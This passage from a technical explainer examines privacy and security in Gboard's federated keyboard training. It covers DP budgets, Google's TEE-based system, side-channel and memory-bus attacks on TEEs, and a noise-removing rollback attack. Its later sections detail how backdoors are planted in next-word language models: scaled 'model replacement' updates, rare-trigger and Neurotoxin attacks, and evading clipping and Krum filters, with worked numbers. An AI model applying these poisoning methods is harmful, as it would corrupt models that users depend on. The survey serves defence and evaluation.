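The objection to the middle tier is that an ε of 10 allows one person's data to make a rare disclosure 22,000 times as likely. Kairouz and colleagues write that a meaningful guarantee requires ε to be a small constant, but in the same paper they argue that training with differential privacy is much better in practice than training without it, even when ε is large. McMahan and Thakurta similarly defend large budgets on the grounds that any finite budget requires the developer to limit how much one user can influence the model.

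Most of the evidence for this practical benefit comes from audits in which researchers insert unusual phrases into the training text of some simulated users, train the model, and test whether it completes them. *Understanding Unintended Memorization in Language Models Under Federated Learning* (Thakkar, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that models with user-level privacy resisted memorising phrases inserted thousands of times across more than a hundred users. The survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that adding differential privacy to federated learning further reduced the number of planted phrases that researchers could extract, in some cases to zero.

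These results are better than the formal guarantee suggests. For a secret shared by 100 phones, ρ grows by a factor of 10,000, so a budget like the Spanish model's would give no useful guarantee. Clipping and noise evidently prevented memorisation in cases the guarantee doesn't cover.

An audit shows only that one extraction method failed on one kind of phrase, and Udsa and colleagues suspect that results may differ for ordinary text. The 2020 Gboard model also passed a test with planted phrases, although it had no meaningful formal guarantee. Passing such a test therefore can't show that ε = 9 is small enough.

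The value of ρ gives a better idea of what the guarantee is worth. Suppose an attacker has to decide whether Anna's phone contributed to a model, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. Pillutla and colleagues show that with Gaussian noise this is at least as hard as telling apart two bell curves of width 1 whose centres are √(2ρ) apart. That limits how often even the best possible attacker can be right:

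| Model | ρ | ε | Highest possible share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian Portuguese, launched with BLT | 0.022 | 1.23 | 54% |
| US English, 2023, with secure aggregation | 0.25 | 4.49 | 64% |
| Spanish (Spain), 2022 | 0.81 | 8.9 | 74% |
| Portuguese (Portugal), 2023 | 1.86 | 13.69 | 83% |

A coin toss would be right 50% of the time. The guarantee is therefore still meaningful at ε = 8.9, though an attacker could still learn something. The factor of 7,300 for this ε applies to extremely rare results, because Google's δ is so small. The percentages are also worst cases, which assume that the attacker has every intermediate model and knows all the other phones' updates, and that Anna's updates reach the clipping limit and point in the same direction each time she takes part.

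Each budget in the table covers a single training run and excludes the experiments Google runs to tune its settings. In 2023, Google trained two models on phones in Spain, one to predict the next word (ρ = 0.35) and one to rank words during typing (ρ = 0.89). If Anna's phone contributed the same text to both, its total ρ is 1.24, which corresponds to an ε of about 12 by the simple formula. Later models trained on that text would raise the total.

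## Training inside sealed hardware: Google's 2026 system

Gboard's privacy guarantees depended on a server that nobody outside Google could inspect. If the server had saved the phones' updates or left out the noise, users would not have known. In September 2026, Daly and colleagues described a system that lets outsiders check what the server does. It was already in production for Gboard, and they announced it publicly on 2 October. Phones now encrypt the training text and upload it instead of computing updates themselves. Trusted execution environments (TEEs) on Google's servers decrypt the text, train the model on it and release only noisy versions of the model.

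*Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) set out the basic design, which Google used first for statistics and later for training. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which a language model inside a TEE summarises how people use AI tools, and only differentially private totals leave the TEE.

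### How a server proves which program it runs

A TEE's secrecy helps Anna only if she would accept the program running inside it. She can check the program through remote attestation, in which the processor signs a report on what it is running.

According to *SNPGuard* (2024), each AMD processor contains a unique secret, from which it derives a key for signing these reports. Takagi and Hasegawa (2025) write in *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* that a report typically contains a hash of the running code and a signature that others can trace back to the manufacturer. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes completely if even one character of the file changes.

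Suppose the approved program has the fingerprint 7f3a (real ones are much longer). If Google added a line that saved everyone's messages to a disk, the fingerprint might become c092, and the chip would sign a report containing c092. Google publishes the source code in a form that always compiles to the same file, so outsiders can calculate the fingerprint themselves, but they still have to read the code to find out whether it is safe.

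### One upload, from phone to model

Before Anna's phone sends anything, it fetches an encryption key from Google's key service, a program that runs in its own cluster of TEEs. The phone also gets an access policy, which lists every program that is allowed to process her upload. For a training run, the policy contains the full Python training program and the fingerprints of the software underneath it, from the firmware up.

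The phone then checks that the key service's software and the access policy both appear in a public transparency log, a list that anyone can read and that Google can't change unnoticed. The phone does this with a short cryptographic proof instead of downloading the log. Without the log, Google could give Anna's phone a permissive policy that no auditor ever sees.

If the checks succeed, the phone finishes its part by encrypting the text, tying it to the policy and uploading it to ordinary storage.

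Some days later, Google starts the training program in a TEE called the root. The root sends its attestation report to the key service, which releases the decryption key only if the report matches the policy on Anna's upload. The root then checks the reports of other TEEs and divides the work among them. An engineer who wants to read Anna's messages can copy the encrypted file and run any program on it, but the key service gives the key only to the program listed in the policy.

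The key service erases its keys after a set time. If keys last 30 days and collecting the uploads takes six, training has to finish in the remaining 24. Outsiders can't verify this deadline, because a TEE has no fully trustworthy clock. Cheu and colleagues note that phones do not upload if the clock is far off, which gives Google a reason to keep it accurate, but they describe the deadline as best-effort.

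Auditors can read the policy to see how the program protects privacy. An example policy in the 2026 paper contains a program that stops if its zCDP budget exceeds 0.58. The program may load settings that Google keeps secret, such as its own method of preparing each person's text. The privacy guarantee must hold whatever Google loads, and it does if the program handles each person's text separately before clipping and adding noise.

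This design blocks several of the attacks described earlier. The server receives no updates that it could invert, and it can't send phones an altered model, because phones no longer compute gradients. Fake phones also can't weaken the noise, as they could under distributed differential privacy, because the program adds all of it.

### Why no round may run twice

A training run of several thousand rounds must be able to resume after a crash. But an operator who could resume it from any earlier point could also remove noise that the program had already added.

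In a simple pattern, the server subtracts half of the previous round's noise. Round 1 releases a + e₁, where a is Anna's update, and round 2 adds the noise e₂ − ½e₁. Suppose the operator restarts the TEE a hundred times from the end of round 1, each time filling round 2 with fake phones whose text it knows. After subtracting the fake phones' updates, it has a hundred results of the form e₂ − ½e₁, each with a new e₂. If fresh noise has a standard deviation of 1, averaging these results reduces the standard deviation of the e₂ part to 0.1, so the operator knows ½e₁ to within about 0.1 and e₁ to within about 0.2. It can then subtract its estimate of e₁ from a + e₁ and see Anna's update with only a fifth of the intended noise.

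Takagi and Hasegawa, of the Japanese company LY Corporation, warn that a TEE doesn't prevent this attack by itself. A TEE can store its progress in encrypted form outside the sealed hardware, but it can't detect whether the operator has given it back an old copy (a rollback) or started two TEEs from the same copy (a fork).

Google's system addresses this by recording progress in the key service. The root TEE can release a model only if the key service updates its record in the same step. Daly and colleagues give the example of a program that saves its progress after every round and releases a model every ten rounds. If it crashes in round 206, a new TEE can resume from the progress saved after any of rounds 200 to 205. It cannot resume from an earlier point, because it would then release round 200's model a second time with different noise.

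The TEEs store the record in memory, along with the decryption keys. An operator who restarted the whole cluster to erase the record would also erase the keys, leaving the uploads unreadable.

Takagi and Hasegawa see two drawbacks in this kind of design: the record is lost if most of the cluster crashes, and the software that keeps several TEEs in agreement is complex and prone to bugs. They propose that a random sample of phones check the server's record in each round instead. An operator can't fill the sample with its own phones, and a forged record might pass with a probability of only 1 in 100 million. Their method needs only one TEE and little trusted code, but it also needs phones that respond during training, which Google's new system no longer has.

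### More phones and better-spaced turns

Collecting all the text first also made training more efficient. Daly and colleagues compared the two systems on a Japanese model, using 3,000 rounds and 6,500 phones per round for both.

In the old system, 35.5 million phones were available at some point during the 38 days of training, but only 8.5 million contributed. Of the rest, 20.5 million never received any work from the server, and 6.5 million received some but never finished it. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. Most of the available phones that didn't upload in time had no suitable text.

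The 3,000 rounds provided 19.5 million turns. The old system divided them among 8.5 million phones, an average of 2.3 turns each, and phones that were available often or at unpopular hours were more likely to get turns. The new system gave each phone 1.1 turns on average and didn't favour phones that were available more often.

Fewer turns and longer gaps between them both reduce the privacy loss. The old system could only enforce a gap with a timer, but the new program can go through the stored uploads like a deck of cards, using every one before it starts again. These are the figures for an English model after 5,000 rounds:

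| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Most turns per phone | 8 | 3 |
| Shortest gap between a phone's turns | 561 rounds | 1,822 rounds |
| Noise multiplier needed for ρ = 0.232 | 9.54 | 5.16 |

For a fixed schedule and noise pattern, ρ is inversely proportional to the square of the noise multiplier. With equal noise, the old schedule would have used (9.54 / 5.16)² = 3.4 times as much of the privacy budget as the new one. The drop from eight turns to three accounts for a factor of about 2.7, if every turn uses the same amount. The rest presumably comes from the longer gaps, which also allow a better pattern for cancelling the noise.

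All of this gain comes from scheduling the stored messages, which a company could do equally well if it collected everyone's messages on an ordinary server. The sealed hardware (TEEs) is there to make storing the messages acceptable.

With 11.8 million uploads and 6,500 per round, the program uses every upload twice in about 3,640 rounds. A slightly longer run has to use some phones' uploads a third time, and needs noticeably more noise. Daly and colleagues tried only one combination of settings per model, so other settings may work better. They also suggest hiding from the operator which uploads the program uses in each round. This would restore the advantage of random selection, which Google couldn't use when it depended on phones connecting.

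### The live test

Daly and colleagues then compared English models on real Gboard users, with 3.5 million devices in each arm. The best model from the new system had a privacy budget of ρ = 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the existing production model when recalculated for the same type of noise. Training took three weeks instead of two months. People typed at about the same speed with both models and changed Gboard's suggestions about equally often.

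The new ρ is a third of the old one, but ε falls by only 44%. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the simple formula from the previous section gives an ε of about 4.7 for the new model and 8.3 for the old one. ε falls less than ρ because, at these values, it depends mostly on the square root of ρ. An attacker guessing whether Anna's phone contributed can now be right at most 63% of the time, down from 71%.

The paper's abstract also lists better accuracy as a benefit, but in this test the gains were in privacy and speed, and users would hardly have noticed a difference.

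The largest model Google has trained this way has 10 million parameters, which is still on the scale of the old system. Daly and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the old system could reliably train only models with millions of parameters. Eichner and colleagues had hoped the new design would make it possible to train models as large as today's chatbots on private data. The keyboard models needed as few as 14 server machines, but much larger models may require graphics processors inside the TEEs and faster communication between the root and the other machines.

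### Is it still federated learning?

Google's 2026 system isn't federated learning under a widely used 2019 definition, which requires each participant's raw data to be "stored locally and not exchanged or transferred".

Daly and colleagues proposed a different definition of federated learning in 2024. Several parties still solve a machine-learning problem together, coordinated by a service provider, but their text no longer has to stay where it is. Participants should keep control over their data, which programs may use it, and how those programs anonymize the results. Daly and colleagues reasoned that a definition should specify how well a system protects privacy and leave open how it does so. Google also had practical reasons for the change, because phones were too weak to train large models and nobody could verify what its servers did.

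It is fair to be suspicious when a company redefines a term two years before launching a product that the old definition would have excluded. Ordinary people also understand the promise "Your messages never leave your phone." The new promise is that nobody can read the messages after they leave. To believe it, Anna has to trust a chip manufacturer and hope that competent outsiders have read the code. If the protection fails, the attacker gets her actual words, along with those of millions of other people whose uploads Google is storing for weeks.

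The old promise was weaker than it sounded. Suliman and Leith recovered people's sentences from the updates that Gboard's phones sent, so sending an update was often little better than sending the text itself. For most Gboard models, only Google's internal rules kept its staff from doing the same. An outsider could, with considerable effort, inspect the software on the phone, but not the server. The new system gives a dishonest employee much less opportunity to do this, provided that the hardware works.

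Outside federated learning, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) argue that TEEs haven't resolved the conflict between AI features and encrypted messaging, in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, a post for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group.

### What researchers can get out of a TEE

Eichner and colleagues argue that private text leaks only if the hardware fails and someone with access to the rest of the system exploits the failure. But they left physical attacks, processor flaws and side channels out of the first version of their threat model. Researchers have since demonstrated all three on AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, the two technologies that Google's system uses.

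A side channel is an indirect trace of a computation, such as how long it takes or which parts of memory it uses. A TEE hides the contents of its memory, but the machine's operator still manages that memory and can see which parts the program uses and when.

*SNPeek* (Zhang, Cheu and colleagues, 2025) applied this to Google's open-source code for counting common entries across many phones. Suppose the attacker submits 99 fake reports of "normal.com", and Anna's phone then reports either the same address or "embarrassing.com". If it reports "embarrassing.com", the list has two entries instead of one, so the program takes an extra step. On a simplified version of the code, the attacker could tell the two cases apart every time. Adding noise to the counts doesn't prevent this, because the attacker doesn't use the counts. Padding the list with a random number of dummy entries, about 200 on average,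 hid the extra step, but an earlier stage of the program still revealed which address Anna's phone had reported. The maintainers acknowledged the problem and said they were working on stronger protection.

In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues recovered text from Intel's TEEs. A language model looks up each word of a prompt in a table before processing it, and the operator can watch which parts of the table the program reads. The reconstructed prompts were on average 91.5% similar to the originals for Llama 3.2 and 94.2% for Gemma 3. Training also involves looking up words, so keyboard text could presumably leak in the same way unless Google's program disguises the lookups. Hornetz and colleagues built a table that produces the same pattern for every word, with an acceptable slowdown. In its reply, also titled *TDXRay* (2026), Intel says that software inside the TEE can prevent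 such attacks by following its guidelines, which leaves the work to companies like Google.

Physical attacks have become cheap. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) summarise an attack they made public in October 2025. For less than $1,000, they built a device that sits between a server's processor and its memory and records the encrypted traffic. Identical data at the same address always looks the same after encryption, and they used these repetitions to work out the key that an Intel machine uses for attestation. Anyone with such a key can certify a program as sealed when it isn't. If Google's key service accepted such a forged report, it would release the keys to people's text.

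AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix, because its product was never meant to resist physical attacks. Intel takes the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025) and also applies it to two earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory.

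More attacks followed in 2026. DDRop uses a device costing under $200 to make the processor read outdated data from memory, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. Intel and AMD again replied that physical attacks were outside their threat models. Mior and Skyfall, two attacks on AMD's TEEs, require no physical access. They let an operator who controls the server's basic software read protected memory, and Mior can also forge attestation reports, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (November 2026). Google's example policy sets minimum versions for AMD's firmware so that the key service can reject machines that lack an update, but this helps only with flaws that an update can fix.

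There is also a lot of trusted code that could contain undiscovered flaws. Intel added 34,862 lines to the software at the core of TDX between versions 1.0 and 1.5, according to *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026), and earlier reviews had found vulnerabilities in both versions.

How much these attacks matter depends on whom Anna is worried about. An intruder who steals the stored uploads, or an engineer who has no control over the servers' basic software, gets only encrypted files. But the people who run Google's data centres have both the physical access and the control over the servers that the attacks need. Chuang and colleagues report that some TEE users now check whether a machine is in a secure data centre. For Gboard, that data centre would presumably belong to Google, so the check would protect Anna from others but not from Google, whose honesty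 she wanted to verify.

Google's aggregation system from May 2026 adds a second layer of protection by keeping contributions encrypted even inside the TEE until it has added them up. This would help the training system too, but it isn't possible at present because the training program has to work on the text itself.

### What a hostile phone can still do

Daly and colleagues report no experiments with phones that try to corrupt the model, so readers have to infer how the new design affects poisoning.

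An attacker who controls a phone should have fewer options in the new system. In the old one, the phone could send any update, even one that didn't come from real text. Now the phone supplies only text, and the program in the TEE computes and clips the update. Keeping the phone plugged in all day doesn't give it extra turns either. In the Japanese run, a thousand attacker-controlled phones would have made up about 0.006% of the uploads, and most rounds would have included none of them.

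A phone can still upload fabricated sentences written to teach the model false or offensive suggestions. Encryption hides these from Google's staff along with real messages, so any filter has to run inside the TEE. Cheu and colleagues concede that the key service doesn't keep out fake participants. These don't weaken the privacy guarantee, but someone who could create a few hundred thousand of them would supply a noticeable share of the training text.

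## Planting a backdoor in a next-word model

In the original form of federated learning, a hacked phone can send the server any update the attacker chooses. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) showed in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* that one such update can plant a backdoor. They trained a next-word model on Reddit posts and made it complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious", while it predicted other text as well as before. Ordinary users trigger this kind of backdoor by typing the phrase. An attacker could use it to advertise a brand or slander a competitor.

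### How one update outweighs the other 99

Suppose 100 phones with equal weight take part in a round, and one parameter of the shared model is 0.50. The attacker has trained a private copy that contains the backdoor, in which the parameter is 0.90. If the attacker sends the difference, 0.40, the server divides it by 100 and the parameter rises only to 0.504.

So the attacker multiplies the difference by 100 and sends 40. Late in training, the honest phones' changes point in different directions and nearly cancel. If they add up to 0.3, the new value is

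0.50 + (40 + 0.3) / 100 = 0.903

Doing this for every parameter replaces the shared model with the attacker's copy, which is why Bagdasaryan and colleagues call the attack "model replacement". If G is the current shared model, X the attacker's copy and m the number of phones, the attacker sends m(X − G), and averaging the updates moves the shared model from G to roughly X.

An attacker who doesn't know m can start with a small factor and raise it each time the server picks them, until the backdoor appears. If the server weights phones by their number of training examples, an attacker can also gain influence by exaggerating that number. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a software package for comparing attacks and defences under the same conditions, avoids this risk by giving every phone equal weight.

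### The Reddit experiment

Bagdasaryan and colleagues treated 83,293 Reddit users as separate devices and picked 100 at random for each round. Each user had written 247 posts on average. The model was a recurrent network with 10 million parameters and a 50,000-word vocabulary, similar in kind to Gboard's keyboard models but somewhat larger.

The attacker trained their copy of the shared model on 1,000 sentences whose endings they had replaced with the trigger phrase and the chosen word. They computed the loss only on the chosen word and used a tenth of the honest users' learning rate. This kept the copy close to the shared model and preserved its accuracy on other text.

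After a single malicious update, the model completed the trigger phrase with the attacker's word almost 100% of the time. The backdoor then faded as honest users continued training, but even one of the weaker ones, "like driving Jeep", worked more than 20 rounds later. Backdoors lasted longer if the trigger phrase was unusual and the attacker's word was common, probably because few honest users typed anything that would overwrite them. Backdoors planted in the first rounds, when the model was still changing a lot, faded quickly, but those planted after 1,000 rounds tended to last. The attacker could also plant ten backdoors with one update, and each worked at least 90% of the time.

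An attacker who controls several phones is likely to be picked more often. When the attacker controlled 8 of 80,000 participants (0.01%), the backdoor worked 50% of the time on average over 100 rounds. The server would pick one of those eight phones only about once in 100 rounds, so this average probably includes many rounds before it first picked one.

Poisoning only the training text, without scaling up the update, was much less effective. The paper's introduction gives 400 as the number of malicious participants needed for the same result, but its results section gives 2.5%, which would be about 2,000. By either figure, an attacker needs at least 50 times as many phones. This should make Google's 2026 system harder to backdoor, because a malicious phone can contribute only false text.

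### Clipping and a little noise

The obvious remedy is to clip each update, which means limiting its length. With a limit of 1, clipping shrinks the attacker's update from 40 to 1, so the parameter moves by 0.01 instead of 0.40.

Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, tested this on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 participants per round. The attacker wanted the model to read certain people's sevens as ones. Even with a malicious participant in every round, limiting the length of updates to 3 largely stopped the backdoor and hardly affected accuracy on other digits. Most honest updates were shorter than 2, so the limit rarely changed them. A limit of 5 was too loose on its own, but adding a little random noise weakened the backdoor further. Researchers call this combination "weak differential privacy" because the noise is too small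 to give a useful privacy guarantee.

Sun and colleagues also found that attacks worked much less well when fewer than 1% of the participants were malicious.

Text models seem harder to defend against backdoors than digit-recognition models. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) reports that a clipping limit of 10 reduced a backdoor's success rate from 90% to 26% on an image model, but three backdoors in a Reddit word-prediction model still worked 60% to 70% of the time. Adding weak noise lowered two of these rates only to 57% and 55%. Part of the difference between the models may come from the settings, because the same clipping limit can be tight for one model and loose for another.

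### Backdoors that fit within the limit

Clipping slows the attacker down. In the example, moving the parameter from 0.50 to 0.90 in steps of 0.01 takes 40 malicious updates, and updates from honest phones may undo part of the change in between. Attackers therefore looked for changes that honest phones' updates would not undo.

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, planted backdoors on rare inputs. For example, an attacker might train the model to complete sentences about Athens with insults. If few other people type about the city, their phones' updates do little to counteract the backdoor. To get past clipping, the attacker pulls the model back within the permitted distance during training, so that the finished update is short enough for the server to accept unchanged.

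Wang and colleagues planted backdoors of this kind in several models, including a next-word model for 80,000 simulated Reddit users, with 0.5% to 1% of the participants malicious. With well-chosen settings, the attack got past clipping, weak noise and several filters for unusual updates, but they tested those defences on images and on tweets labelled as positive or negative, not on next-word prediction. Stronger noise stopped the backdoor in an image model but also lowered the model's accuracy, most of all on the rare images.

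*Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea to the model's parameters. In any round, a few parameters receive most of the honest phones' changes. Suppose the last combined update changed four parameters by 0.9, −0.7, 0.01 and 0.02, and the attacker wants to change them by 0.5, 0.3, 0.4 and −0.2. Honest updates would soon overwrite the first two changes, so Neurotoxin sets them to zero and trains the backdoor using only the last two parameters. In a real model, the attack avoids only the small percentage of parameters that change most.

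The table shows how many rounds the backdoor's success rate stayed above 50% after the attacker left. All the experiments used a recurrent next-word model, Reddit text and clipping. The backdoors made the model complete common phrases with insults about groups of people.

| Experiment | Ordinary attack | Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|
| 10 devices per round | 11 | 67 |
| 10 devices per round, a single common word as trigger | 32 | 122 |
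| 10 devices per round, weak noise | 13 | 41 |
| 100 devices per round | 56 | 154 |

The attacker took part in dozens of rounds to plant these backdoors, and in 150 rounds in the last experiment. Noise affected Neurotoxin more than the ordinary attack, probably because it also changes the parameters Neurotoxin relies on, which honest clients' updates barely change. In the third row, Neurotoxin's backdoor lasted 41 rounds with noise and 70 without it.

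These lifespans may be too favourable to the attack. Dao and colleagues found that the Neurotoxin experiments used the same data to plant the backdoor and to test it. The attacker also needs two successive models to see which parameters are changing, and a phone rarely receives two models in a row.

A few dozen rounds is also a short time for a keyboard model. Google's 2022 Spanish model trained for 2,000 rounds in six days, so 67 rounds would have taken about five hours. An attacker would have to be active near the end of training, which they can't schedule unless they control many phones. If they succeeded, the backdoor would be in the finished model, and users would have it until Google replaced that model.

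### Why filters remove honest users too

A server could also replace the average with a rule that ignores unusual updates, such as taking the median for each parameter. If five phones send 1, 2, 2, 3 and 1,000, the median is 2, however large the attacker's number is.

Taking the median of the phones' changes instead of the average doesn't work well, because people's typing differs too much. Suppose one phone in five belongs to someone who writes about insulin, and the phones send changes of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0.5 for a parameter in that word's embedding. The average is 0.1, so the model would learn a little about the word, but with the median, which is 0, it would learn nothing. If the model has separate input and output matrices, every phone whose owner didn't type a word sends exactly zero for that word's input embedding. The median would therefore be zero for any word that fewer than half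 of the phones had used, which is most of the vocabulary.

The model can still learn common words with a median, so its overall accuracy falls less than this example might suggest. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained their Reddit model without any attack, it predicted 16.2% of words correctly with the median and 19.3% with the average.

Another rule, Krum, compares all the updates in a round and keeps only the one with the closest neighbours. This can help an attacker, because honest updates are scattered. Suppose four honest phones send −8, −3, 4 and 9, and two malicious phones send 0.9 and 1.0. If Krum adds up each update's distances to its two nearest neighbours, 1.0 has the smallest total, 3.1, while the best honest update, 4, has a total of 6.1. The server adopts the attacker's update and discards the rest, and the attacker doesn't have to scale the update up. In a test with 1,000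 participants, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that Krum was very likely to pick the attacker's model even if the attacker controlled only a tiny fraction of the participants.

Krum stopped some simpler attacks in Wang and colleagues' tests, but it also excluded honest participants with unusual data. They gave ten honest participants correctly labelled pictures of an airline's planes that were missing from everyone else's data, and Krum never selected their updates. The equivalent for a keyboard model would be ignoring people who write in a dialect or about a rare disease.

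More elaborate detectors have the same problem, since they must tolerate a wide range of honest updates. An attacker who knows the detector can add a term to the training loss that penalises unusual updates, and so train a backdoored model whose update falls within that range.

### How many phones could an attacker control?

In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues argue that researchers have exaggerated the danger by assuming far too many malicious phones. Some papers assume the attacker controls 25% of participants, which would be 250 million phones for an app with a billion installations. Two of the four people who wrote *Back to the Drawing Board* worked at Google, which runs an app of that size.

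An attacker who wants to send arbitrary updates has to break into each phone's software and stay undetected. Buying the phones would cost about $25 each, before paying engineers to keep up with changes to the app. Someone with those resources could make more money from bank fraud or ransomware. Shejwalkar and colleagues, drawing on the literature and discussions with experts, consider 0.01% of phones a realistic ceiling for attackers who send arbitrary updates, and 0.1% for those who only feed the phones false data.

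They then tested attacks that try to make the model worse overall. Under plain averaging, attackers at the 0.01% ceiling reduced the accuracy of a model that recognises handwritten characters by 10 percentage points according to the paper's introduction, but by about 2 according to its results section. With clipping, the loss was at most about 1 point in all three datasets. Clipping protected the models about as well as the more complicated filters.

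This is strong evidence that a few phones can't ruin a large fleet's model, but much weaker evidence about backdoors in a keyboard, because the study used images and shopping records rather than text and deliberately left out backdoors. An attacker who wants to damage the whole model has to work against every honest user, while one who wants to change the ending of a rare sentence may face almost no opposition. Zhang and colleagues raise this objection too. The eight Reddit users who planted a backdoor in 2018 also made up exactly 0.01% of the participants, although the server in that experiment didn't clip their updates.

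The 0.01% ceiling is also less reassuring for a language with far fewer than a billion phones. The German Gboard model had 3.24 million available phones, so 0.01% is 324 phones, which would cost about $8,000 at $25 each. On average, fewer than one of them would take part in each round of 6,500, and with clipping, each one that did could move the average by at most 1/6,500 of the clipping limit. The sceptics' case for keyboards therefore depends on clipping and large cohorts at least as much as on the price of phones.

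Tests since 2025 haven't settled the question for language models. Dao and colleagues repeat the Reddit task with all 83,293 users and 100 per round, but assume that the attacker controls 10% of users, a thousand times the sceptics' upper limit of 0.01% for hacked phones. *FedGraph* (2026), which proposes a way to filter updates when fine-tuning large models, gives the sceptics some indirect support. In its tests, one type of backdoor worked 13% of the time with one malicious participant, 15% with two and 73% with three. The false-alarm rates are consistent with a group of about ten participants, so three attackers would be nearly a third of the group. Neither study shows what an attacker with 0.01% of a phone fleet could do to a language model when training clips updates and averages thousands of them.

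Shejwalkar and colleagues consider arbitrary malicious updates unlikely when the participants are organisations such as hospitals and banks, which sign contracts and maintain their computers professionally. But a single dishonest or hacked member would make up a much larger share of a consortium than any attacker could control in a fleet of phones.

### Proving that a hidden update is short

Clipping works only if someone enforces it, because a hacked phone can skip it. A server that sees each update can measure it and clip it if it is too large. Secure aggregation hides the individual updates, so the server can't clip them or use defences based on medians or filters.

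Zero-knowledge proofs resolve part of this conflict by letting a phone prove a statement about its update without revealing anything else. The phone first sends a commitment, which is like a number in a sealed envelope. The server can't read the number and the phone can't change it later, but the server can check certain arithmetic relations between committed numbers.

Suppose the phone has to prove that its number is between 0 and 7. It writes the number in binary, commits to each of the three digits, and proves that

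- every digit b satisfies b(b − 1) = 0, which is true only for 0 and 1
- 4 times the first digit, plus 2 times the second, plus the third equals the number in the first envelope.

For the number 5, the digits are 1, 0 and 1. For 40, no three digits satisfy both conditions, so the phone can't produce a valid proof. The phone can prove a similar bound on the sum of an update's squared entries, which limits the length of the whole update.

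Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, added such proofs to secure aggregation, with a separate commitment for every number in the update. *EIFFeL* (2021) describes a system that can run any check on hidden updates and leave out those that fail, but it spreads the work among the participants, who have to exchange a great deal of data. Bell, Gascón and colleagues (2023), in *ACORN*, found a way to commit to the whole update in just 32 bytes and to keep the proof small. They compared the systems for 1,000 phones with 262,000 numbers each:

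| System | Data per phone | What the server can do about an oversized update |
|---|---|---|
| No secure aggregation | 0.7 MB | Shorten it |
| Secure aggregation without proofs | 1.0 MB | Nothing |
| RoFL | More than 51 MB | Detect it |
| EIFFeL | 240 GB (extrapolated) | Leave it out |
| ACORN-detect | 1.0 MB | Detect it and abandon the round |
| ACORN-robust | 1.4 MB | Identify the phone and leave it out |

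These figures are for proofs that no single entry is too large, and assume that up to 5% of the phones misbehave or drop out. If up to a third might do so, ACORN-robust needs 14 MB per phone. EIFFeL is more practical for small groups and models. With 100 participants, 10 of them malicious, it took 2.4 seconds per step to train a model that recognises handwritten digits, and the model was as accurate as one trained without an attack.

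In ACORN-detect, one of ACORN's two versions, a malicious phone can't corrupt the model with an oversized update, but it can force the server to abandon any round it joins. The other version, ACORN-robust, prevents these forced aborts, but Bell and colleagues prove its security only for a server that follows the protocol.

Computing time is now a bigger obstacle than data. An ACORN-detect proof for 250,000 numbers took a laptop up to 80 seconds. If the time grows in proportion, a proof for the smallest Gboard models, which have 2.4 million parameters, would take up to 13 minutes per turn on the same laptop, and longer on most phones. Google did not use secure aggregation for most of its Gboard models, so for those the server could have measured each update directly.

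The proofs also show only that an update is short, not that it is honest. Lycklama and colleagues tested length limits on image models. A limit stopped an attacker who had one chance to replace the model, and a suitably tight one also stopped an attacker in every round from changing how the model classified common images. It did little against backdoors on rare images. The attacks by Wang and Zhang and their colleagues would pass these checks because their updates stay within the limit from the start.

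### What differential privacy guarantees against a few phones

The inequality behind user-level differential privacy limits both what the model can reveal about Anna and how much she can change its behaviour. If a certain completion would almost never occur without her phone, she can't make it likely, whatever she sends within the clipping limit.

In Gboard's 2023 training, the noise was seven times the clipping limit, so a single attacker's update in one round moves the model much less than the noise does. Seven attackers in the same round can match the noise if their updates all point in the same direction.

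The guarantee weakens quickly as the attackers' number grows, because k cooperating phones raise ρ by a factor of k², just as k phones that share a secret do. Suppose that, without an attack, only one training run in a million would produce a model with the attacker's chosen completion. Using the same bell-curve bound as for guessing whether Anna took part, the guarantee allows attackers to raise this chance to at most:

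| Malicious phones | Brazilian Portuguese model (ρ = 0.022) | Spanish model, 2022 (ρ = 0.81) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003% | 0.025% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 95% |
| 10 | 0.4% | Almost 100% |
| 20 | 29% | Almost 100% |

These are worst cases, and a real attacker would probably need many more phones. But the most that sceptics think an attacker could control, 0.01% of phones, is still hundreds of phones even for German, and at that level the formal guarantee doesn't rule out any outcome.

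In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiment with clipping and noise, the attack worked for some trigger sentences when 50 of the 1,000 participants in a round were malicious. With ten times as much noise, the backdoor still worked 25% of the time. Settings that stopped the attack also made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text. Google has since largely avoided that loss of quality by using larger cohorts, but these don't help against an attacker who controls a fixed share of the phones, because the number of malicious updates grows along with the honest ones. To make up 5% of an average Gboard round, as in the experiment, an attacker would need 325 phones in the round, which would require controlling 162,000 of the 3.24 million German phones.

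Attackers have also begun to adapt to this defence, and *Your Privacy My Cloak* (2026) is devoted to backdoors in differentially private federated learning.

The guarantee also assumes that malicious phones stay within the limits on how long their updates are and how often they take part. In Google's older system, a hacked phone could presumably ignore the timer that spaced its turns, unless the server also checked. In the 2026 system it can't evade either limit, because the sealed hardware does both the clipping and the scheduling.

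## Poisoning the federated fine-tuning of chat models

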